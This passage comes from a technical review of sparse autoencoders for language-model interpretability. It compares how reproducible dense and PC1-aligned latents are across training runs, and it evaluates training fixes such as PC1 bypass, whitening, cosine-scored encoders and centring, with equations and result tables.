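ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty share at least 95% of their top latents in every model. The penalty also makes the rest of the dictionary more reproducible. In GPT-2, these SAEs share 78% of their full dictionary, compared with 47% for TopK. In the six models with the highest PC1 shares, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each share a smaller fraction of their top 50 latents than of their full dictionary. The JumpReLU SAEs in this comparison reset their thresholds at intervals instead of learning them, so the JumpReLU result may not apply to the Gemma Scope SAEs.

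Gated SAEs give inconsistent results. Their usual penalty acts on the values that decide whether a latent fires, but not on some of the parameters that set how strongly it fires. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the strengths, which raised top-50 sharing from 11% to as much as 98%. With a smaller weight on the added penalty, sharing was 89% when the penalty could adjust only the parameters specific to strength, and 10% when it could adjust only the shared encoder. The results also depend on small changes in the original penalty. In Pythia-6.9B, raising its coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%.

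In the two Gemma models, the top latents recur more often than the rest under all five designs. These models have the lowest PC1 shares of the group, which fits the explanation, but PC1 still holds most of the variance in both. Pythia-70M has a PC1 share only slightly higher than Gemma-2-2B's, yet its top 50 latents recur no more often than the rest. PC1 share alone therefore doesn't determine how unstable the top latents are.

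The exception also depends on how researchers measure importance. The Gemma models are stable when latents are ranked by the effect of removing them, but not when they are ranked by a common shortcut. The shortcut multiplies a latent's strength by the gradient of the loss with respect to that strength, which estimates the effect of a small change. With this shortcut, Delisle and Tan found top-50 sharing of 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, below the 58% for their dictionaries.

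### Density and the dispute over dense latents

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Researchers often call a latent dense if its density exceeds 10%, and some papers call these "high-frequency latents". L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so it equals the sum of all the latents' densities. An SAE with an L0 of 64 can therefore have at most 640 latents with a density of 10% or more.

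Dense latents fit poorly with the aim of describing each token by a few specific features, and many are hard to interpret. Common evaluations can also miss them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents hardly penalises an SAE for having some that fire often but are hard to interpret, and they explored weighting each latent by how often it fires. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, and 100 of the latents each fire on 20% of tokens. Those 100 make up 0.6% of the dictionary but a quarter of the active latents on an average token. If they scored 0 for interpretability and all others scored 1, the plain average would be 0.99 and the weighted average 0.75.

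Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, changed the sparsity penalty to discourage dense latents. A commenter on the post objected that dense latents might be basis directions for a part of the activations that really is dense. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The commenter also asked why a penalty should depend on how firing rates are spread over latents and not just on their average, which at least relates to how briefly one can describe the activations.

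The team replied that this kind of failure was plausible and that they had released the method as a proof of concept, not as a better way to train SAEs. They defended ad hoc training methods as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The reader agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what matters. Neither side claimed to know that dense latents are artefacts.

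### Evidence for a dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the density comes from the language model. They mainly studied Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, but also trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 activations from a billion tokens.

They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, whereas one trained after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents still had many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also reports no new dense latents after this kind of removal. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents, as their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

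Many dense latents come in opposed pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where w is a latent's row in the encoder matrix and d its direction in the decoder. If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but the paper found no such copies. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9, and the same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had also reported such pairs.

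One would expect pairs if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs one latent for each sign. A dense quantity can therefore produce two dense latents. If it is positive about as often as it is negative, and the SAE reconstructs it at every token, each latent fires on about half of all tokens.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted dense latents into types with automated tests.

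| Type | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic currently active in a text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of encoder weight in the last ten singular directions of the output matrix |
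| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| PC1 | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine with PC1 above 0.75 |

The evidence is strongest for a pair of nullspace latents at layer 25. Their activity closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the residual stream's component along these latents lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers held RMSNorm's scale factor fixed. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through the normalisation. Other nullspace latents had little effect on entropy.

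The interpretation of context-binding latents is less certain. Steering the model along such a latent moved its continuation towards whatever topic the latent had marked in the same text. When a language model judged the continuations for the best-performing pairs, 2% to 5% of cases were unclear with examples from that text, compared with 53% to 80% with examples from other texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these directions hold the current topic, whatever it is, but acknowledge that the latents could represent a general property that is hard to describe.

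The tests identify fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, so they do not claim that every dense latent is meaningful.

### Whether tiles are dense latents

A latent that fires only on outliers can't reach the 10% threshold for being dense, whether or not outlier tokens are included, because outliers make up less than 3% of tokens in the models where Delisle and Tan counted them. To count as dense, a tile would also have to fire on many ordinary tokens.

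Delisle and Tan counted how many latents with an alignment of at least 0.01 fired on outliers and on ordinary tokens. Dividing the average number active per token by the total number of these latents in the dictionary gives their average density, but Delisle and Tan did not report densities for individual tiles.

| Model | Active per outlier token | Active per ordinary token | Number in the dictionary | Average density |
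|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.1 | 2.9 | 67 | 5.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 1.3 | 68 | 4.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2 | 26.9 | 106 | 26% |

On outlier tokens, almost all of the 64 latents that each of the three SAEs can activate per token come from this group. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, only one to three of these latents fire, so most tiles there are not dense, although the averages don't rule out a few that are. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 62 tiles fire almost exclusively at the start marker.

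In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, PC1-aligned latents fire on about a quarter of all tokens on average, so at least some of its tiles must be dense. This may be because outliers shift the mean. Based on the PC1 share and outlier frequency given earlier, an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean is about 17 times the squared length of its content. The decoder's fixed offset could account for this shift, but the SAE appears to use tiles to represent part of it.

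The dense latents in Gemma Scope have a different origin from most latents that tile the dominant direction. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained without start markers, so their dense latents can't have formed to reconstruct the outliers there. Without special tokens, PC1 accounts for only about 15% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues do not mention excluding start markers when training the TopK SAEs in their deletion experiment.

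The two groups also differ in geometry and depth. Tiles fire together on the same token, each adding a little in the same direction along PC1. The latents in an opposed pair point in opposite directions, so using both at once has no benefit for the SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, whereas PC1 is more dominant in the middle of the model than near the end.

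Dense PC1 latents resemble the canonical latents more than they resemble the tiles. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found one opposed pair that reconstructs most of PC1. The pair remained when they changed the SAE's L0 or dictionary size, and few more appeared. In the earlier algebra, this is the solution that needs the fewest latents, with one well-aligned latent for each sign. The two canonical latents that Delisle and Tan found in their own Gemma-2-2B SAE may be a pair of this kind. The number of tiles, however, depended on sparsity. In GPT-2, halving the number of active latents from 64 to 32 reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to 35.

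*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's decoder bias. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean activation, so if the bias tracks the mean, latents similar to the bias would also be close to PC1. This might not hold for SAEs trained without outliers, and most dense latents in Gemma Scope are not close to PC1. Stolfo and colleagues reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance, but the later paper found that, apart from one pair, dense latents had only a small part of their length in the top five principal components.

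### A dense subspace without individual features

Like tiles, individual dense latents vary across random seeds, but the subspace they span is stable. This finding comes from the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The paper by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues doesn't test this, because it compares dense subspaces between layers, not seeds.

Such a pattern can arise without tiles. Suppose the model uses every direction in an r-dimensional subspace on every token. For any set of r perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_r that spans it,

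$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (b_i \cdot x)\,b_i$$

An SAE with an opposed pair of latents for each bᵢ reconstructs x exactly with r active latents. Rotating the bᵢ within their subspace gives another set that reconstructs x equally well with the same L0, so different runs can find the same subspace but divide it differently.

An L1 penalty doesn't necessarily determine which set of latents the autoencoder learns. For the point (1, 1), latents along the two axes need a total strength of 2, while latents rotated by 45 degrees need only 1.41. For the point (1.41, 0), the totals are reversed. If the activations are spread equally in all directions, every rotation has the same average penalty. The penalty can therefore select a particular set only if the spread is uneven.

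The deletion experiment has the same limit, because it shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace, but tiles would give the same result. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs on activations without PC1, a repair known as bypass, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to zero. PC1 is a real direction that GPT-2 uses, but the tiles that reconstructed it were an arbitrary product of each training run.

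The subspace spanned by PC1-aligned latents is only partly stable. Delisle and Tan compared these subspaces between runs on a scale where 1 means that one contains the other. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 0.36, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. In GPT-2, the average was 0.68, but the score expected by chance was already 0.59 because the latents spanned more than half of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size overlap heavily. The abstract of the workshop paper gives no comparable figure for dense latents.

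Individual latents have to be tested directly, and tiles do badly on such tests. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe what each latent responds to and another use the description to predict where it fires. Predictions for the 100 most important GPT-2 latents, many of them tiles, scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen latents. The gap depends on the models used, though, and when the two models swapped roles, the important latents scored 0.67 and the random ones 0.71.

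Delisle and Tan got a clearer result from a test of behaviour. They tried to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" by editing five latents chosen from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After they excluded PC1-aligned latents from the ranking, it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2 and 32% of the time in Pythia-1.4B.

Some dense latents, such as the pair that affects the entropy of predictions, pass tests of this kind, but passing doesn't show that a latent matches a single feature. For example, latents that track sentences are hard to distinguish from those that track paragraphs because full stops and line breaks often occur together. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may combine two related features, since a combination works just as well for reconstruction. If individual dense latents change from one run to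 the next, many are probably such combinations.

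## Training methods that keep outliers from dominating

Training an SAE on squared error gives PC1 and the outlier tokens the same large weight they have in the MSE metric, so they affect which latents the SAE learns as well as its score. Researchers have tried four changes to training, each aimed at a somewhat different problem.

| Method | Change | Problem it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
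| PC1 bypass | Remove PC1 from the input and add it back to the output | One direction with most of the variance | One more number per token |
| Whitening | Rescale the principal components to similar variance | Very unequal variance across directions | A matrix multiplication before encoding and another after decoding |
| Cosine scoring | Make a latent's strength depend mainly on the input's direction | Tokens with long vectors | 8–10% more training time |
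| Centring | Start the decoder's offset at the centre of the activations | A large constant shared by all tokens | An estimate of the centre before training |

### PC1 bypass

Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the SAE's task:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training activations and the direction of PC1, v₁.
2. Subtract μ from each activation, then subtract the component along v₁.
3. Train an ordinary TopK SAE to reconstruct what remains.
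4. When using the SAE, add the removed component and the mean back to its output.

The full reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + D\,z\big(P_\perp(x-\mu)\big) + v_1 v_1^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

where z(·) is the encoder and P⊥ deletes the part along v₁. The last term copies one number per token straight from the input. The language model therefore keeps the signal that its attention sinks need, and the latents have no PC1 component left to tile.

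The table compares bypass with standard training. Top-50 sharing is the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recur in another training run.

| Model | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Fall in content FVU | Fall in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
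| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Without bypass, the most important latents in the first six models were shared across random seeds less often than the rest of the dictionary. Bypass raised their sharing from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary changed much less, staying between 44% and 68%. Bypass therefore makes the most important latents much more reproducible, but the dictionary as a whole still depends on the random seed.

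Several controls link the improvement to PC1. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing one principal component raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave rates between 74% and 90%. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, bypass brought no improvement. Delisle and Tan also tested crosscoders, SAEs that encode two sets of activations together. Removing PC1 from both sets raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction from each left it at 1–3%.

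Image models are an exception. In DINOv2, bypass lowered sharing across all active latents from 29% to 17% and reduced content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333.

#### Reconstruction at an equal budget

Bypass improves reconstruction far more in Qwen-2.5-7B than in the other models. At outlier tokens, it frees almost all of the 64 active latents to represent content, because they no longer have to reconstruct PC1. In Qwen, the average squared content error at outliers fell from about 21,000 to 2,500, which accounts for two-thirds of the total improvement. In GPT-2, 84% of the improvement came from ordinary tokens, but the error on those tokens fell by only 2%.

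Bypass also has an unfair advantage in these figures because it passes on the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 latents. Delisle and Tan therefore retrained it with 63 latents, so that it also used a total of 64 numbers per token. This version kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

The splice results in the table come from one SAE per model. In a separate test with three SAEs per model but fewer texts, the equal-budget version lowered Qwen's loss from 2.505 to 2.465 and produced smaller reductions in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-2's loss was slightly higher with bypass (4.116) than without it (4.114), so the table's 8.3% reduction for GPT-2 may not be reliable.

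#### Interpretability and probing

Delisle and Tan repeated their test of how well a latent's description predicts where the latent fires. For the 100 most important latents in GPT-2, bypass raised the score from 0.47 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.72 when the two language models swapped roles. Scores also rose in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed by at most about 0.03.

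The drop in Llama may be weak evidence about the quality of the new latents. Tiles in that model fire almost exclusively at the start marker, so a short description is enough to predict their firing perfectly. GPT-2's texts have no such marker, so its tiles fire on whatever word comes first, which is harder to describe.

Probing accuracy hardly changed. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic or emotion from 20 latents, and the average difference between bypass and standard SAEs was below one percentage point in every model. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. This would be expected if tiles carry little information about the text, since the procedure for choosing latents would not select them anyway.

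#### Excluding aligned latents afterwards

Someone who already has a trained SAE can leave it unchanged and drop the PC1-aligned latents from the importance ranking, as in the previous section. The top 50 remaining latents are about as reproducible as those from bypass and have similar effects. In GPT-2, removing one raises the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.014 under bypass and 0.097 for the original top 50.

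In the test that edits five latents to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", exclusion did about as well as retraining:

| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned latents excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The rates are low partly because the edits were small. When Delisle and Tan doubled the size of each edit, exclusion succeeded 49% of the time in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, and bypass succeeded 49% of the time in GPT-2 and 30% in Qwen.

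Excluding outliers is therefore enough for choosing latents to study, but it can't improve the reconstructions, so anyone who wants to insert an SAE into a model like Qwen-2.5-7B has a reason to retrain. Neither method explains PC1. In Qwen, the component along PC1 seems to mark which tokens are outliers, and a bypass SAE passes that information on without describing it.

### Whitening

Researchers can also whiten an SAE's input, which rescales every principal component instead of removing one:

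$$y = (\Lambda + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2}\,V^{\top}(x - \mu)$$

Here the columns of V are the components, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances λᵢ, and ε is a small constant, as in whitened FVU. The SAE encodes y, and the inverse transformation turns the SAE's output back into an ordinary activation. In the worked example, the outlier's displacement shrinks from 1,130 units to about 11. The content keeps its size if it is spread evenly over 100 directions.

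The effect on training depends on where the loss is computed. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* applies the sparsity penalty to latents in the whitened space but measures squared error after reversing the transformation. Ignoring ε, that error is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

so an error of a given size in whitened units still counts in proportion to the component's variance. This version makes the encoder's task easier and stops an L1 penalty from punishing the large strengths that PC1 needs, but it leaves PC1's weight in the reconstruction loss unchanged.

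The paper motivates whitening with a two-dimensional simulation that mixes two sparse sources to produce correlated data. The sparsest code was also the closest to the true sources only when the data was whitened. The simulation has no outliers, so it supports whitening only as a general way to handle correlated data.

The main experiment compares SAEs with and without whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at several levels of sparsity. The table gives averages on SAEBench. Single-latent probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a task. The last two rows measure the effect of removing 20 latents. One measures how well this removes an unwanted association, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender, and the other measures how well it removes one class without disturbing others.

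| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing an association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The probing gain is about five points in both designs. The paper also highlights a 372% improvement in removing one class, but the score rose from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below that of a TopK SAE without whitening. For TopK SAEs, neither removal score changed significantly.

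The increase in model loss from splicing in the SAE roughly tripled, although the paper calls the loss of fidelity minor. The change looks small as a fall in loss recovered from 0.990 to 0.968 because that scale is compressed. For ReLU SAEs, the increase in model loss more than doubled.

#### A direct comparison with bypass

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with whitening and with bypass on the same data, at 64 numbers per token. They set ε to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance and averaged the results over three seeds.

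| Model | Method | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| | Bypass | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| | Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.00435 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| | Bypass | 0.00428 | 0.134 | 4.116 |
| | Whitening | 0.00492 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 0.0440 | 0.198 | 3.042 |
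| | Bypass | 0.0434 | 0.195 | 3.036 |
| | Whitening | 0.0491 | 0.200 | 3.041 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening lowered content error by 39.4% and bypass lowered it by 37.6%, but whitening also raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard SAE's value. About three-quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, though that error is only 0.07% of PC1's variance. Whitening therefore looks almost four times worse than bypass by total FVU, even though the model's loss is the same with both methods and neither does much damage to its predictions.

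Whitening and bypass give similar content errors in Qwen because, at this value of ε, whitening mainly shrinks PC1 to roughly a tenth of the variance and barely changes the relative sizes of most other components. This makes it a softer form of bypass. In the other two models, whitening had no clear advantage over bypass, and in GPT-2 it raised the loss slightly.

### Cosine-scored encoders

An ordinary encoder computes a latent's strength from an inner product, so long vectors produce large strengths even for latents whose directions match them poorly. *Size Doesn't Matter* replaces the inner product with a score based on cosine similarity:

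$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\,\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

wᵢ is latent i's encoder direction, scaled to length one, and a and b are learned parameters. If a is 0, the vector's length has no effect on the score. If a is 1, the score is an inner product again, up to a constant factor. A second version gives each latent its own b and its own exponent, which is a shared value plus an individual offset. The decoder and the squared-error loss stay the same, so this method changes which latents fire but not how much each error counts in the loss.

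The scores had to depend partly on length. Without a scale factor, they lie between −1 and 1, which is too small for the decoder to build vectors with lengths in the hundreds. In a short run, the version without the factor explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents never fired.

#### The Qwen3-8B experiment

The main comparison uses BatchTopK sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents, of which 80 are active on average, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The first two rows are averages over three training seeds.

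| Measure | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Explained variance, longest quarter of tokens | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With separate exponents, probing accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points at the same overall explained variance. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, while the separate ones averaged 0.08. None of the separate exponents exceeded 0.5, so training never came close to restoring the inner product.

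According to the paper, the standard SAE fills its dictionary with latents that respond to vector length. Of its 64,450 working latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. According to an appendix, the average vector length for these activations was 9,689, 48 times the average token's, so many of them probably occur at outlier tokens. When both SAEs were restricted to the latents they share, the probing gap shrank from 14.9 points in one pair of runs to 2.0. The paper concludes that the standard SAE never learns many of the useful latents.

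Another experiment in the same paper makes that conclusion less certain. It replaced the encoder's score in SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, without changing the weights. Using the cosine score in a standard SAE raised probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the 0.766 of an SAE trained with that score. Using inner products in the cosine SAE lowered accuracy to 0.698. At this amount of training, the standard dictionary evidently contained most of the directions that the probes needed, but the length factor obscured them. The swap lowered explained variance by about 0.1 in both cases, so changing the score after training isn't a substitute for training with the cosine score.

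The size of the gain also varies, from 7 to 12 points, though the cosine SAE was ahead in every comparison. Standard SAEs had probing accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different tables of the paper, with nominally the same settings and 50 million tokens. Language-model judges found about 20% of latents interpretable with either score, so the advantage doesn't extend to the typical latent.

#### How −184 and 0.77 can both be true

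As with the length bands discussed earlier, the score for a quarter of the tokens divides by the variance within that quarter. If V is the total variance and V_q the variance within quarter q,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sum_{q=1}^{4} \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{V_q}{V}\,\mathrm{FVU}_q$$

An explained variance of −184 is an FVU of about 185, but it can add little to the overall FVU if V_q is a tiny part of V. Suppose the total variance is 1,000 and the variance within the longest quarter is 4. The mean squared error at those tokens is then about 740. Because they are a quarter of all tokens, they add 185 to the average over all tokens and 0.185 to the overall FVU. The other three quarters could bring the overall FVU to 0.23, an explained variance of 0.77. The paper explains its two numbers this way.

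The same paper's other measurements make this explanation hard to accept if they all cover the same set of tokens. An overall FVU of 0.23 would limit the variance within the longest quarter of tokens to at most 0.5% of the total. But the standard SAE's reconstructions of these tokens were 9.5 times as long as the original vectors. If that ratio is typical of the quarter, the error at each token is at least 8.5 times the vector's length, and the squared error is at least 72 times the squared length. The average squared length of the longest tokens is at least the total variance, so the overall FVU would be at least 18, a quarter of 72. The numbers would fit together more easily if the overall FVU left out some outlier tokens that the quarter includes.

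#### Exceptions and costs

The standard SAE beat the version with separate exponents on only one probing task, sentiment, by 3.5 points. The version with a shared exponent scored slightly higher than the standard SAE on that task too (0.924 against 0.915). The paper suggests that vector length carries information about sentiment. In Gemma-2-2B, the probing gain was only 3.4 points.

Deep layers of models with LayerNorm are the clearer exception. The paper tested whether cosine similarity or the inner product better predicts how much a direction affects the model's output. In Pythia-2.8B, cosine similarity was the better predictor for nearly all latents at an early layer but only 40% at layer 24. Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B showed similar declines. The paper's speculative explanation is that LayerNorm preserves some information about length when it subtracts the coordinate mean. This can't be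 the whole reason, because LayerNorm's output, like RMSNorm's, doesn't change when the input vector is multiplied by a positive constant.

Cosine-scored SAEs are also more sensitive to changes in scale. Multiplying vector lengths by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training reduced explained variance by 4.5% to 5.8% for cosine-scored SAEs and by 1.8% to 3.4% for standard SAEs.

### Centring and latents that never fire

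An activation coordinate can be large without varying much across tokens. If it is close to 1,000 at every token, it adds a nearly constant offset to all activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that such offsets can leave most of a dictionary unused.

At the start of training, the SAE's offsets are usually zero, so latent i's strength before ReLU is

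$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no text can raise the sum above zero, so ReLU always sets the latent to zero. Under TopK, even a latent whose first term is moderately positive can fail to activate on any text, because the latents best aligned with μ always fill the top k. A latent that never activates, which researchers call dead, gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

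Simon and colleagues measure the offset against the variation between tokens:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For randomly initialised latents and normally distributed activations, they derive the share that starts out dead:

$$P_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\mathrm{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

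Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens and represents the largest fluctuation that a latent is likely to meet. The term t_k is the bar for entering the top k, equal to Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) for n latents. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the formulas give:

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
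| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

They tested these predictions on 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. They normalised each token before computing γ so that differences in vector length would not hide the offset. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. The ReLU formula sometimes predicts too many dead latents because real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

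Training can fix the problem by learning the offset, but it does so slowly. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. A common remedy, an extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, helped at moderate values of γ but not at high ones.

Centring removes the constant term from the start. Simon and colleagues initialise the decoder's offset at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. This cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to almost zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE four times as large captured 73. Centring changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have small offsets.

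#### Offsets and PC1

Centring does not solve the problem of PC1, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean in all their SAEs and still found tiles and inflated scores. In the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of latents were still dead at initialisation, and whitening reduced this to zero.

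Outlier tokens can also make the arithmetic mean a poor centre. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they pull the mean so far along PC1 that its distance from an ordinary token is about four times the token's content length. Subtracting the mean would therefore leave ordinary tokens with an offset (γ of about 4) large enough to keep most latents out of the TopK at the start of training. This may partly explain why only 5,098 of 14,336 latents fired regularly in a standard SAE for that model, compared with 7,638 under bypass, which removes the offset together with PC1. A geometric median would stay close to the ordinary tokens, and Simon and colleagues report that it works better than the mean in some models.

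### Where the results conflict

The studies differ most on probing. Whitening improved single-latent probing by about 5 points and cosine scoring improved it by 14.6, while bypass made almost no difference. The number of latents doesn't explain this, because Delisle and Tan also tested bypass with one-latent classifiers and found changes between −2.6 and +1.8 points. The models, tasks and training data differ, so the studies don't show which method is best for probing. They do suggest that the gains don't come from removing PC1. Whitening and cosine scoring alter how every latent responds to ordinary tokens, whereas bypass mainly affects about 1% of the dictionary.

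The two whitening studies also report different effects on fidelity. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* found clearly worse predictions across its two models, while Delisle and Tan found almost no change in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of ε is a likely cause. The first paper's very small value gives directions that contain mostly noise the same variance as the rest, and the paper suggests that its SAEs may use latents to represent noise. Delisle and Tan's larger value avoids this.

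The evidence suggests that normalising each activation before training works less well than cosine scoring. In GPT-2, dividing each centred activation by its length gave a content FVU of 0.138, compared with 0.137 for standard training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates raised content FVU from 0.32 to 0.47 and the loss from 2.50 to 2.66. In ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that per-token normalisation reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without it. Normalisation changes the reconstruction target as well as the encoder's input, so a small error in an outlier's direction becomes a large one when the user restores its length. A cosine-scored SAE still trains on the original vectors, and errors at outliers keep their full weight in its loss.

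## Does high explained variance show that features are sparse?

Some researchers treat an SAE's reconstruction score as evidence about the language model as well as the SAE. A feature is sparse if the model uses it on only a small share of tokens. The argument that a model's features are sparse has two premises:

1. An SAE with few active latents per token explains most of the variance in the model's activations.
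2. This would be impossible unless each activation were a sum of a few sparse features.

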